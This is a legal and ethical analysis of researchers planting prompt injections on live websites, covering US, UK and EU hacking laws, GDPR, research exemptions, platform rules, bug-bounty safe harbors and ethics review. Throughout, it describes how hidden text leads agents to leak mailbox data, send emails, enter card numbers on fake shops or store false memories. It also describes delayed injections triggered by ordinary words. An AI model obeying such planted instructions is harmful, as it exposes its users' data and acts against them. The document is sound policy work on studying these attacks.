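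A claim about planted text may fit California's law better than the CFAA. Section 502 of the state's penal code covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer *or causes it to be accessed*. Its definition of access includes causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions. The law could therefore cover a person whose hidden text enters a stranger's agent and changes what it does.

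The Ninth Circuit accepted in the Perplexity case that California's definition might be broader, but it rejected Amazon's state claim, like the federal one, because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. That reasoning does not settle whether the user would have a claim against someone who planted an injection, and no court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

### Can a victim legally strike back?

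The CFAA has no exception for private self-defence. Subsection (f) exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a company's efforts to defend its server from attack. A defender who uses a decoy to take control of an intruder's computer may therefore commit the same offence as the intruder.

The law is less clear about text that only makes an attacking agent stop. The defender leaves the text on their own system, and the intruder's agent takes it. But the defender intends to stop a program from working, and under *Pulte Homes* reducing someone's ability to use a system can count as damage. Tracebit's traps may therefore meet the intent requirement more clearly than a researcher's harmless string does.

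A prosecutor would have little reason to charge a server's owner for making an intruder's agent quit. An innocent contractor or the owner of a stolen AI account would have more reason to complain, but would probably struggle to sue under the CFAA over a single incident, because a bill like the one in Tracebit's tests is far below the $5,000 threshold.

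## How do British and European laws treat it?

The main British hacking offence could cover a planted injection more easily than the CFAA, because a person can commit it by causing someone else's computer to act, without entering it. EU law sets narrower minimum rules, which member states can exceed. No British or European court appears to have applied these laws to a planted injection, and there seems to be no published commentary on the question. The analysis below therefore relies mainly on the statutes' wording, but also draws on a few older cases on other subjects.

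### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Three offences in the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* are the most relevant.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causing a computer to perform any function in order to get unauthorised access to a program or data | Intent to get the access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent to impair a computer, program or data, or recklessness about it | 10 years |
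| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining an article for use in such offences | Usually intent that someone will use it this way; for supply, believing this likely is enough | 2 years |

#### Section 1: causing a computer to give access

In this Act, "access" means much more than entry. A person secures access to a program or data by causing a computer to alter, erase, copy, move, use or output it, and running a program counts as using it. If hidden text makes a stranger's agent copy a message from a mailbox and post it publicly, the text's author has arguably caused a computer to copy and output data without the right to control that data or the consent of anyone who has that right.

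The author could argue that the user or the agent did the copying. English courts treat another adult's free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the chain of causation, as the House of Lords held in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a case about a drug death. But an agent is not an adult, and a user who never saw the hidden text did not make an informed choice. The argument is stronger if the agent described the action and the user approved it.

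Most researchers have a better defence in their lack of intent. Someone who publishes a page to test their own agent intends to access only their own computer. Foreseeing that a stranger's agent might also obey is not intent, although a jury may infer intent if the researcher knew this was virtually certain. A researcher who wants strangers' agents to obey does have the intent, and the Act does not require that intent to be directed at a particular computer.

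A researcher could break British law even with a harmless payload, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require damage, financial loss or valuable information. An instruction to add an odd word to a summary makes the agent's program run in a way the researcher chose, which could count as using the program. The defence would be that anyone who sends an agent onto the web accepts that it will react to what it reads.

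The High Court considered a similar argument about email in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a former employee had sent a company about five million messages. It held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary email, but not to a flood meant to disrupt the system. By analogy, a user probably consents to their agent reading a page, but not to the agent obeying hidden commands. A visible request for the agent to name its model is harder to classify. Prosecutors must consider the public interest and would be unlikely to bring a case over one odd word, but that does not make the conduct lawful.

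#### Section 3: recklessness about outsiders

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation, hinder access to a program or data, or make data less reliable. It applies even if the effect is temporary or the person causes the act instead of doing it directly. An instruction to delete files fits easily. One that makes an assistant save a false fact in its memory could also fit, because it makes stored data less reliable.

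Sending an email from the user's account, as the agent did in Li and colleagues' experiment, might also qualify. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case, the High Court said that making a computer record a message as coming from someone who did not send it affects the reliability of the computer's data.

Recklessness is enough for this offence, so a researcher could be guilty without wanting to impair anything. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that a person is reckless if they take a risk they are aware of, and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. A researcher who estimated that 20 strangers' agents would follow the injected instructions was aware of the risk. Whether taking it was reasonable would depend on what the payload did, what precautions the researcher took, and whether they could have answered the same question using a closed replica.

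The prosecution would also have to prove that the researcher knew the act was unauthorised. Lack of that knowledge may be the best defence for someone who planned to test only their own agent, because publishing a page on one's own site is authorised. A prosecutor would answer that the relevant act is what the stranger's agent did, and that the researcher knew no stranger had agreed to it. The law's wording does not settle whether foreseeing that strangers' agents might visit the page counts as knowing the act was unauthorised.

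#### Section 3A: making or supplying the text

An "article" includes data in electronic form, so the text of an injection could be one. A researcher who writes it only to test their own agents does not intend it to be used in an offence. Giving a working injection to other people is riskier, because a supplier commits an offence if they believe someone is likely to use it for a crime, even if they hope nobody will. Knowing only that misuse is possible should not be enough to make the supplier guilty.

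### The EU directive and the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that commits countries to making certain conduct a crime. The UK and the US have joined it. Directive 2013/40/EU builds on the convention and sets minimum rules for every EU country except Denmark. Prosecutors bring charges under the national laws that implement the directive, not under the directive itself.

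The directive's main offences are:

- **Illegal access** (Article 3): accessing all or part of an information system by infringing a security measure.
- **System interference** (Article 4): seriously hindering or interrupting a system, for example by inputting, transmitting or deleting data.
- **Data interference** (Article 5): deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, or making it inaccessible.
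- **Illegal interception** (Article 6): using technical means to intercept non-public transmissions of data.
- **Tools** (Article 7): making or distributing certain tools, such as programs designed mainly for these offences and passwords, with the intention that someone use them to commit one.

An injection that deletes a stranger's files fits Article 5 well, and one that only adds an odd word to a summary probably fits none of the five. Theft from a mailbox is less clear because the agent is already logged in. A court would have to decide whether overcoming the model's training to follow its user counts as infringing a security measure. Member states can drop the requirement that a security measure be infringed. The Portuguese provisions quoted by the Council of Europe raise the maximum sentence for illegal access to three years if security rules were broken, which implies that access can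 be a crime even when none were.

Each offence requires the person to act "without right", meaning without authorization from the owner or another right holder of the system, or without permission under national law. A user who lets an agent read their email has not authorized a stranger to direct the agent. However, a country can permit certain research in its national law even without the owner's agreement.

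The directive's offences also require intent, which seems to protect a researcher who was only reckless, though less so in countries that define intent more broadly than English law does. In Germany, a person who recognizes that a result is possible and accepts it can be found to have acted intentionally. A researcher there who foresaw outside visitors and published anyway could be in much the same position as under section 3 of the British Act.

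### When is the captured data personal?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The UK kept a similar law after leaving the EU. If an outsider's agent sends back a name, an email address, a card number or a system prompt that contains the user's saved profile, that will normally count as personal data.

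A model's name or a canary is not personal data by itself, but it usually arrives with an IP address and a time. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing IP address can be personal data if the site's owner has legal means of identifying the visitor that are reasonably likely to be used. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court confirmed that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. An agent running on a home computer may therefore send the researcher personal data by opening a page. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the researcher may see only an address shared by many customers, and would need the vendor's records to identify any of them.

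The GDPR applies even if researchers promise not to save the data, because collecting it counts as processing. Li and colleagues would have been responsible for any stranger's card number that reached their server, however quickly they deleted it.

A researcher who receives personal data needs a legal basis for processing it. Outsiders who don't know about the test cannot have consented, so a private researcher might rely on legitimate interests instead, which requires weighing the research against the person's rights and reasonable expectations. Capturing real card numbers would be hard to justify on that basis, because the researcher could answer the same question by giving dummy numbers to their own agent.

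Researchers must also collect no more than they need and keep it secure. They generally have to tell people within a month that their data has been collected, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If captured data leaks, researchers have 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A payload that makes agents post login codes in a public thread would be very hard to reconcile with these duties.

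The GDPR can also apply to a researcher outside Europe. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026 Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of offering goods or services, even free ones, to people in the European Economic Area. Monitoring people's behaviour there can also bring a researcher under the GDPR. It does not apply merely because Europeans can open a page, so an obscure test page in the US would often fall outside it, though a fake shop aimed at German customers might be covered.

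### Do research protections cover outsiders?

#### The United Kingdom

Britain has no special defence for good-faith security research. Computer Weekly reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the government announced plans to amend the Computer Misuse Act. But *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 26 that the government was not expected to introduce the bill until next year.

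The defence may also be very narrow. According to sources briefed on the plans, cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They would also have to be British nationals, hold a professional accreditation that only about 300 people have, and do the tests personally.

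A defence in this form would not help someone who planted an injection. Publishing a page is not scanning, and a researcher who had to stop at the first sign of a flaw could not observe what an agent did next. The plans also do not address whether an AI system's work would count as the researcher's own.

The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US have less restrictive rules and have not reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. The Record also reports that a senior police officer told one researcher who had accessed a criminal's network not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Such an assurance is less formal than the US Justice Department's written policy, and neither binds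 a court.

#### Portugal

Portugal's exemption is already law. According to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*, the decree that contains it was due to take effect on April 3, 2026. The law firm VdA, describing the proposal, says the exemption covers illegal access and interception. It does not offer the same protection for deleting data or disrupting a system.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists two of the conditions: the researcher must not seek an economic advantage or violate data protection law. The researcher must also report the flaw promptly, do no more than is necessary to find it, and cause no harm. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) adds that the researcher must delete any data obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. The law excludes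 some methods, including phishing, social engineering and malware.

A harmless injection might meet these conditions, although the duty to report to the owner of the affected system is hard to meet when the researcher doesn't know who that is. A page that persuades agents to enter card numbers looks much like phishing, even though it deceives software rather than a person. If the page captured a stranger's card number, it would probably also break the data protection condition.

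#### Belgium

Belgium's cybersecurity law of April 2024 protects researchers who look for flaws without the owner's permission. They must not intend to defraud or harm anyone, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw. They must send a first report to the responsible organization and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They cannot publish information about the flaw without the centre's consent.

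Planting an injection on a live website fits this procedure badly. The organization responsible for a weakness in an agent is usually its vendor, but the agent may be running on a stranger's computer and reading a stranger's email. It is hard to argue that hijacking strangers' agents is necessary if the researcher could have verified the flaw on their own copy. An injection on a public page also shows a working attack to anyone who looks at the page's code, which might count as publishing the flaw without consent.

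#### Germany

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft that would have exempted researchers who intended to find a security flaw and report it to the system's operator, the software's maker or the federal cybersecurity office. Their access to the system had to be necessary for finding the flaw. Unlike Portugal's exemption, the draft also covered altering data.

The governing coalition collapsed within days, and parliament never voted on the draft. Anyone relying on a German exemption in December 2026 would need to check whether a later government has enacted one. Even under the 2024 wording, a researcher who could have tested their own agent would struggle to show that they needed access to someone else's agent.

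### Why one page can engage several countries' laws

Agents almost anywhere can read a public page, and the researcher cannot know in advance where they will be. Under the British Act, prosecutors need a significant link to the UK, and it is enough that either the researcher or the affected computer was there. The directive similarly requires member states to have jurisdiction over offences committed by someone on their territory and offences against systems there.

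Suppose a researcher in California publishes an injection, and an agent on a laptop in London follows it and deletes messages from a mailbox in a Dublin data centre. US law could apply because the researcher is in California, British law because the agent's program ran in London, and Irish law because the messages were in Dublin.

One country's research exemption does not apply in other countries where agents read the page. The British Act can also apply to a UK national abroad whose conduct has no other link to the UK, but only if that conduct is a crime where it took place. A British researcher in Lisbon who met the conditions of Portugal's exemption could therefore probably not be prosecuted in Britain for an injection that reached an agent running on a computer in Portugal. If the computer were in Manchester, its location would provide the link to the UK, and the Portuguese exemption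 would be no defence in a British court.

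## Whose permission is needed, and what do platform rules say?

People can give permission only for what they control, so a researcher who hides an instruction in a public post to test a commercial agent may need permission from several parties. The agent's vendor can allow attacks on its product, the host can allow the text on its site, and a person using the agent can allow interference with their own session. A search engine also sets conditions for listing the page.

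Suppose a researcher wants to know whether OpenAI's browser agent will follow an instruction hidden in a Reddit comment. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, accepts reports of planted text that reliably hijacks a user's agent. But OpenAI does not own Reddit, so it cannot give permission to post the comment there. Reddit could give that permission, but it could not consent for a stranger whose agent reads the thread. The stranger could agree to a test of their own agent, but not of an employer's mailbox that the agent can open. None of these parties could consent for the stranger's mother if the hidden instruction made the agent email her.

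The legal terms of GitHub's bug bounty give permission only on GitHub's behalf. GitHub promises not to sue or report researchers who follow its rules in good faith, treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, and waives site rules that would otherwise forbid the testing. But it says it "cannot bind any third party" and will not defend or compensate researchers if someone else sues them.

Under GitHub's acceptable use policies, activity that a bounty permits "must only affect the organization" that authorized it. OpenAI's approval would therefore not entitle a researcher to leave an injection in a stranger's GitHub project, where other people's agents could read it.

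### What the platforms forbid

#### GitHub

GitHub's general rules ban phishing, fake accounts, impersonation, and using its servers to gain unauthorized access to any device, data or account. The rules do not mention prompt injection, but an injection that collects card numbers or login codes would break several of them. GitHub can remove the content and suspend or close the account.

GitHub also bans deceptive information likely to harm the public interest, and names election integrity as an example. Guerra and colleagues put their false page about election audits on GitHub's free hosting service, so GitHub could have removed it under this rule.

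The rules allow more when researchers publish attack text for others to study. GitHub permits material for research into vulnerabilities and exploits, and recommends that the material's owner add a disclaimer and a contact address. A labelled collection of injections in the researcher's own project fits this policy well, but the same text disguised as a bug report in someone else's project does not, because the researcher is then using the attack as well as publishing it. GitHub also says that npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, is mainly for installing and running code, not for research.

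Researchers in GitHub's bug bounty program must keep their tests away from other users. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* forbid testing in projects the researcher does not own and recommend adding an email address that identifies the account as a bounty researcher's.

#### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit's site-wide rules forbid manipulating content and disrupting communities. Each community also has its own rules, and its volunteer moderators can delete posts or ban their authors. Neither the company nor the moderators can approve an experiment on the other's behalf. Li and colleagues' posts advertising a refrigerator that does not exist would be hard to defend under either set of rules.

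Reddit can also close accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before any user sees their content. A researcher who posts from a new account may therefore lose the experiment before any agent reads the post.

Wikipedia has a policy for researchers that prohibits research that disrupts the community or damages articles, even temporarily. Researchers who break this rule can lose the right to edit. A false edit therefore breaks the rule even if the researcher promises to undo it after an hour. Wikipedia also asks researchers to discuss potentially controversial projects with the community first, but editors might learn from a public discussion exactly what to look for.

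#### Google Search

A website's owner does not need Google's permission to publish a page, but Google sets conditions for showing it in search results. Google bans hidden text placed "solely to manipulate search engines". Its examples include white text on a white background, text positioned off-screen, and text with a font size of zero. Google allows text that only screen readers can access if it is meant to help their users.

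Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to May 15, 2026, and explains that it applies existing rules. Nestaas and colleagues used tiny white text to make AI search engines recommend a camera, and aiming the same text at Google's AI answers today would clearly break the policy. It is less clear whether the policy covers hidden text meant only for a user's agent that opens the page later, because that text is not intended to influence Google.

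Some fake business sites could break another rule even without hidden text. Google bans sites that intentionally trick people into expecting a service the site does not provide. The refrigerator shop that Li and colleagues built and the cryptocurrency platform that Luo and colleagues invented both fit this description.

The usual penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the search results, though the page itself stays online. This hardly matters to a researcher who wants the page to stay obscure, but it ends an experiment that depends on ordinary searches. The penalty can apply to a whole site, so a university that hosts a test on its main domain could make its other pages harder to find.

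### What can happen after a breach?

After *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is generally not a CFAA offence by itself, but the website's owner can still sue for breach of contract. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) advises researchers to ask whether a contract binds them, whether the work would violate it, and what the consequences could be.

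Terms of service can bind someone who never read them, but US courts generally do not enforce them against a person who had no meaningful notice of them. Researchers usually need an account to post on a platform, and having created one makes it harder to argue that the terms do not apply.

People who are not parties to a contract cannot breach it. Park and Albert give the example of a researcher who tests a friend's home security system without seeing or accepting the terms the friend agreed to. Similarly, a colleague who helps design an injection but has no Reddit account has probably not broken a contract with Reddit, though other laws still apply. A stranger whose agent obeys the post is not a party either, so they would usually have no claim under the researcher's contract with Reddit.

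Contract damages are usually small. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, put them at or near zero when the researcher has not seriously damaged the website. Companies more often close the account or block access than sue, but some sue to deter others. In 2025, Reddit said it would send formal legal demands to University of Zurich researchers over a secret experiment with AI-written comments.

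Losing an account can be worse for a researcher than paying damages. A ban by the agent's vendor may end a research group's access to the agent it studies, which is more serious than losing one platform to post on.

### Invented businesses and fake accounts

Fraud law is a separate risk. Xiao and colleagues faced it while planning a study of age-verification systems. They had designed the study to avoid unauthorized access, but it would still have required giving the systems false information.

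Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud, and an interstate electronic communication. The scheme must also be one that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded. A researcher who builds a fake shop has clearly deceived people and used the internet to do it, so the best defence is that the researcher never meant to take anything.

Making no money does not rule out a fraud charge, because confidential business information can count as property. If a planted instruction makes a company's agent reveal its system prompt, the company could argue that the researcher obtained its secrets by deception. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent to defraud, but the researcher would be safer if the payload returned only a canary.

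Taking real payments would be much more dangerous. When Xiao and colleagues wrote, courts disagreed about whether a customer who receives exactly what they paid for can still be a victim of fraud. The Supreme Court largely settled the question in *Kousisis v. United States* in May 2025, holding that someone who gets another person's money through material lies can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cause a net financial loss. A researcher who charged customers through an invented shop could not rely on having sent them something of equal value.

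Planted text also deceives software more often than people, and the law on deceiving software is unsettled. Prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud partly because he had disguised his computer while downloading articles from the academic library JSTOR, but the case never went to trial.

Courts have sometimes protected people who deceive others to expose wrongdoing. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover reporters because their only scheme was to reveal any bad practices they found. This reasoning could help a researcher who deceives a vendor to expose a flaw in its agent. It would help less if the researcher ran a fake shop that deceived the vendor's customers, who are not suspected of anything.

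A fake account is easier to defend if it does no harm. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal court found that researchers have a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". The case was a challenge to the CFAA, so the decision does not stop a platform from closing the account.

#### When a false page names someone real

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. According to Park and Albert, a US plaintiff suing over a statement on a matter of public concern must show that the author knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. This normally protects researchers who make honest mistakes about a product, but not those who invent a damaging claim about a real company for an experiment, because they know the claim is false.

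The statement does not have to reach a large audience, and telling one other person can be enough. Whether hidden text counts is a further question, because people may never see it unless an AI system repeats it. A researcher can avoid most of this risk by using invented names and checking that no real person has them, as Luo and colleagues did.

Researchers also need to be careful when describing their results. Park and Albert warn that a sentence like "they ignored the problem for years" implies that the company knew about the problem and deliberately did nothing. A researcher may be able to prove that the flaw exists without being able to prove either of those claims.

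### Do safe harbors cover live sites?

In 2024 several researchers asked AI companies to stop punishing people for independent testing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who reveal flaws. In another paper that year, Longpre and other colleagues called for legal protection for researchers and ways to guarantee them technical access. Guaranteed access matters because a company that promises not to sue a researcher can still close their account.

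On January 20, the bug-bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of commitments for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if others bring claims over authorized work. The announcement does not expressly commit them to keeping researchers' accounts open, although an exemption from the terms should remove the usual reason for closing them.

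According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programs get its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default but have to opt in to the AI version. Researchers therefore need to check which safe harbors a company has adopted. They also need to check which products the company has opened to testing, because adopting a safe harbor does not add products to that list.

The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A vendor that adopts it can waive its own claims over an attack on its agent, even if a stranger was using the agent, but it cannot waive the claims of the stranger or of the website where the researcher put the text. The vendor might write a letter confirming that the researcher followed the rules, but the stranger or the website could still sue. The promise may not apply at all if the stranger's agent is open-source software running on their own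 computer.

OpenAI's bounty explicitly covers indirect injection. A report must show that the attack works at least half the time, which a researcher can do by running their own agent repeatedly against a page that nobody else can reach. The bounty also covers risks from MCP, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Testing for these risks must comply with other companies' terms of service, so a researcher who broke Reddit's rules during such a test would also break OpenAI's.

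CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to reasonably prove a flaw, and forbids them to copy out or delete data. Researchers would find it hard to guarantee compliance with a public payload that collects private information, because they do not choose whose agent reads it.

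None of these promises authorizes a live placement on someone else's site. They are most useful to researchers who test their own copy of an agent on their own page. The Justice Department's research policy may not cover a live placement either. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Prompt injection research is more likely to be covered than most AI research, because prompt injection is a recognized security flaw.

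### May a researcher break the rules in the public interest?

The best argument for breaking the rules is that companies write them partly to protect themselves. Xiao and colleagues point out that terms of service almost always forbid using a website for anything except the company's intended business. If researchers always obeyed these terms, a company could prevent outsiders from checking whether its product was unsafe or discriminatory. Asking for permission does not fully solve this problem, because the company may refuse or try to steer the study.

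Breaking a contract is less serious than committing a crime. Lawyers are allowed to advise a client to breach a contract when the benefit outweighs the consequences, but not to commit fraud. Xiao and colleagues think a researcher could reasonably break a website's terms if they are probably unenforceable, the company is unlikely to act, or the findings would be worth the penalty.

Some studies have broken or bent platform rules with little effect on anyone else. Xiao and colleagues describe researchers who posed as a Facebook advertiser to find out whether Facebook showed job advertisements in a discriminatory way. The researchers advertised only real jobs and collected no personal information about people who clicked. An older study deceived users as well as Facebook. Its researchers used 102 fake accounts to connect with more than 8,000 real users, who did not know they were dealing with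 bots.

The case against breaking platform rules is that many of them protect other people. Reddit's rule against manipulated content saves moderators work and lets readers trust what they find. A researcher who breaks it may accept being banned, but the moderators and readers never agreed to the extra work or the less trustworthy content. Communities also have a reasonable interest in deciding what happens in them, even when an experiment would do no measurable harm.

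This objection is especially strong for planted injections, because the host is usually not the subject of the research. Someone studying OpenAI's agent has no complaint against Reddit or the volunteers who run a forum there. If OpenAI forbids a valuable test, the public-interest argument may justify breaking its terms with the researcher's own account, but it does not justify breaking Reddit's rules just because Reddit is a convenient place to put the text. The argument would be stronger if the study tested Reddit itself, for example whether it removes dangerous injections, and used a harmless payload.

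Some members of a research team can also face more risk than others. Xiao and colleagues note that a tenured professor is in a very different position from a graduate student on a visa, who might lose the right to stay in the country if found guilty of fraud. A professor who decides to break a platform's rules should not ask such a student to open the account.

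## Would an ethics board review it?

A US ethics board could reasonably decide that planting an injection is not human-subjects research, because the study tests software. The board would then have no duty to review the study, but the study could still harm someone. None of the five live placements compared earlier appears to have any reported board decision.

### The US test

The test comes from the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people in research. Under HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), the version printed for the Department of Health and Human Services, a study has a human subject if it meets either of two conditions:

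- The researcher obtains information about a living person through intervention or interaction with that person, and uses or studies it.
- The researcher obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about a living person.

Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. The text dates from 2018, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still treated it as current in April.

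A planted injection could well count as an intervention. If it makes an agent recommend the wrong product, the researcher has changed what the agent's user reads. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computer research, suggests that manipulating someone's environment could include manipulating their computing devices. The argument is stronger for agents than for most devices, because an agent may read its user's email and send messages in the user's name.

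But a person affected by an intervention is a human subject only if the researcher also obtains information *about* that person. A researcher who counts how many agents opened a test address learns about the agents, so a board could fairly call this a study of a product.

### When do logs or returned data change the answer?

Under the second condition, the information must be private and the researcher must be able to identify the person readily. An IP address in a server log usually fails this test in the US, because the researcher would need an internet provider's records to link it to a name. European law can treat the same address as personal data. The US answer could change, because federal agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

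The first condition doesn't require the information to identify anyone. If an injection makes an agent report its user's request, the researcher has obtained information about a person by interfering with their agent, even if the report doesn't include the person's name.

No federal guidance appears to address planted injections, so the answers below come from applying the definition's wording.

| What the researcher gets back | Human-subjects research? | Why |
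|---|---|---|
| A count of agents that obeyed | Probably not | The information is about software |
| The name of the AI model | Probably not | The same |
| The user's request, without a name | Quite possibly | It is about a person, and the researcher obtained it by intervening |
| An email address, saved profile or card number | Very probably | It is private and identifies someone |
| Nothing, but the agent deletes files | Possibly not | The researcher obtains no information about anyone |

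The last row shows a serious weakness in the test. Because the test depends on what the researcher learns, it could exclude a payload that destroys a stranger's files, even though it covers a harmless question about the stranger's request.

A study can also change after it starts. Suppose a researcher expects to receive only canaries, but an agent sends back its user's address. Deleting the address unread is very different from analyzing it. Under the Common Rule, researchers who began without human subjects need a board's approval before involving them.

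The Common Rule applies only to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Many universities choose to apply similar rules to all their research. Guerra and colleagues worked at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and acknowledge only funding from there, so the federal rule may not have applied to their false pages.

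### What would a board have to decide?

Some human-subjects research is exempt from most of the Common Rule, but the exemptions fit planted injections badly. One covers research that only observes public behaviour or uses surveys, interviews or educational tests. An injection goes beyond observation because it changes what an agent does. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance to the study and to any deception, but outsiders whose agents encounter a planted injection have agreed to neither.

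A third exemption covers reuse of information that is already public. It suits researchers who search web archives for other people's injections much better than those who publish new ones.

Without an exemption, the researcher needs either the subjects' informed consent or a waiver from the board. HHS allows a waiver only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, it must also be impractical to do the study without the identifiers. Where appropriate, the researcher must give the subjects more information afterwards.

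The risk condition compares the study's risks with those of daily life. An injection that only asks an agent for an odd word could meet it, but a page that collects card numbers could not. Injections are too rare on the open web to be a daily risk for most users' agents, though a researcher might argue otherwise.

The practicability condition would rule out any study the researcher could do with their own agent on a closed page. Telling people about the study afterwards is also hard when the researcher doesn't know who they are.

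### Applying the Menlo Report

The US Department of Homeland Security funded *The Menlo Report* because computer researchers often affect people they never meet. The report takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule, and adds a fourth. Under the report's approach, reviewers consider whether a study could harm people, whether or not they count as its subjects. That would include someone whose files were deleted because of a planted injection.

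The Reddit experiment by Li and colleagues, in which posts led shopping agents to a card form, is a useful test case for all four principles.

**Respect for persons** requires that participation be voluntary and that researchers respect people who are affected but aren't the study's targets. A stranger whose agent followed the post would have had no choice about taking part. *The Menlo Report* says that a network's owner may sometimes be able to consent on its customers' behalf when researchers can't practicably ask them all. Reddit might be able to consent to a harmless measurement this way, but it could hardly consent to putting a member's card number at risk.

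**Beneficence** means avoiding harm and weighing probable harms against probable benefits. The experiment had a real benefit because it showed that a trusted platform could make an attack work. The researchers reduced one harm by not saving what visitors entered. But their results came from their own agents and test card details, so a stranger's card number would have added nothing to the findings.

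**Justice** concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. Everyone who uses agents could benefit from safer products, but the burden would have fallen on the few people whose agents found the posts and on Reddit's volunteer moderators. The researchers had no scientific reason to choose either group.

**Respect for law and public interest** requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for their actions. Li and colleagues describe the attack openly in their paper, but a stranger would not have known whom to hold responsible.

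### What do security conferences require?

Computer-security researchers publish much of their work at four conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS. All four ask authors to address ethical problems in their work and can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

USENIX Security has the broadest requirement. Since its 2025 conference, every paper has had to discuss ethics, whether or not people took part in the study. Under its guidelines, authors should consider everyone the work could affect, and a board's approval does not by itself make a study ethical. When an experiment involves human subjects or "may put humans at risk", the IEEE symposium requires authors to disclose any approval or waiver from their boards and explain how they treated the people affected.

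None of the four appears to have a rule about experiments that reach strangers' AI agents. Their AI rules mostly cover using AI to write or review papers. Their general wording about people at risk already covers an injection that could expose a stranger's data, but authors can report that risk only if they recognize it.

Conference reviewers also see the paper only after the experiment is over. The threat of rejection may make researchers more careful, but rejecting a paper cannot undo any harm.

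### Which live studies report a review?

Luo et al. and Guerra et al. both include ethics statements, but neither statement mentions an ethics board. Guerra et al. do acknowledge in theirs that outside people or systems could come across the planted pages. Nestaas et al. explain their precautions but do not appear to report a board's decision. The February 2025 paper by Li et al. has no ethics section, and Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, who work for a company, describe no review.

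None of the five papers mentions approval or an exemption from an ethics board. Some of the teams may have consulted a board without saying so, but readers cannot tell whether anyone outside the teams considered the risk to strangers before the pages went live.

A conference can accept a study that planted prompt injections on live websites even if the study reports no ethics board decision. The study by Luo and colleagues appeared at USENIX Security 2025 under a different title, according to the reference list in Guerra and colleagues.

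Two other teams avoided the problem by not planting injections in public. Rossi and colleagues chose not to test injections on web pages because they would have had to leave malicious or inaccurate content online for a long time.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues tested commercial agents using only accounts they had created and data they had made up. Their injections stay inactive until the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". In 30 trials on each of nine products, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, these delayed injections worked 43% to 83% of the time. Plain commands worked at most 3% of the time.

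Szczepaniak and colleagues say that their study involved no human subjects and needed no IRB review. This is convincing because the only data that left an account was their own. The need for review would be much harder to judge if the same text were on a public page, since a stranger's agent might act on it well after leaving the page.

### Three earlier controversies

#### Minnesota's flawed Linux patches

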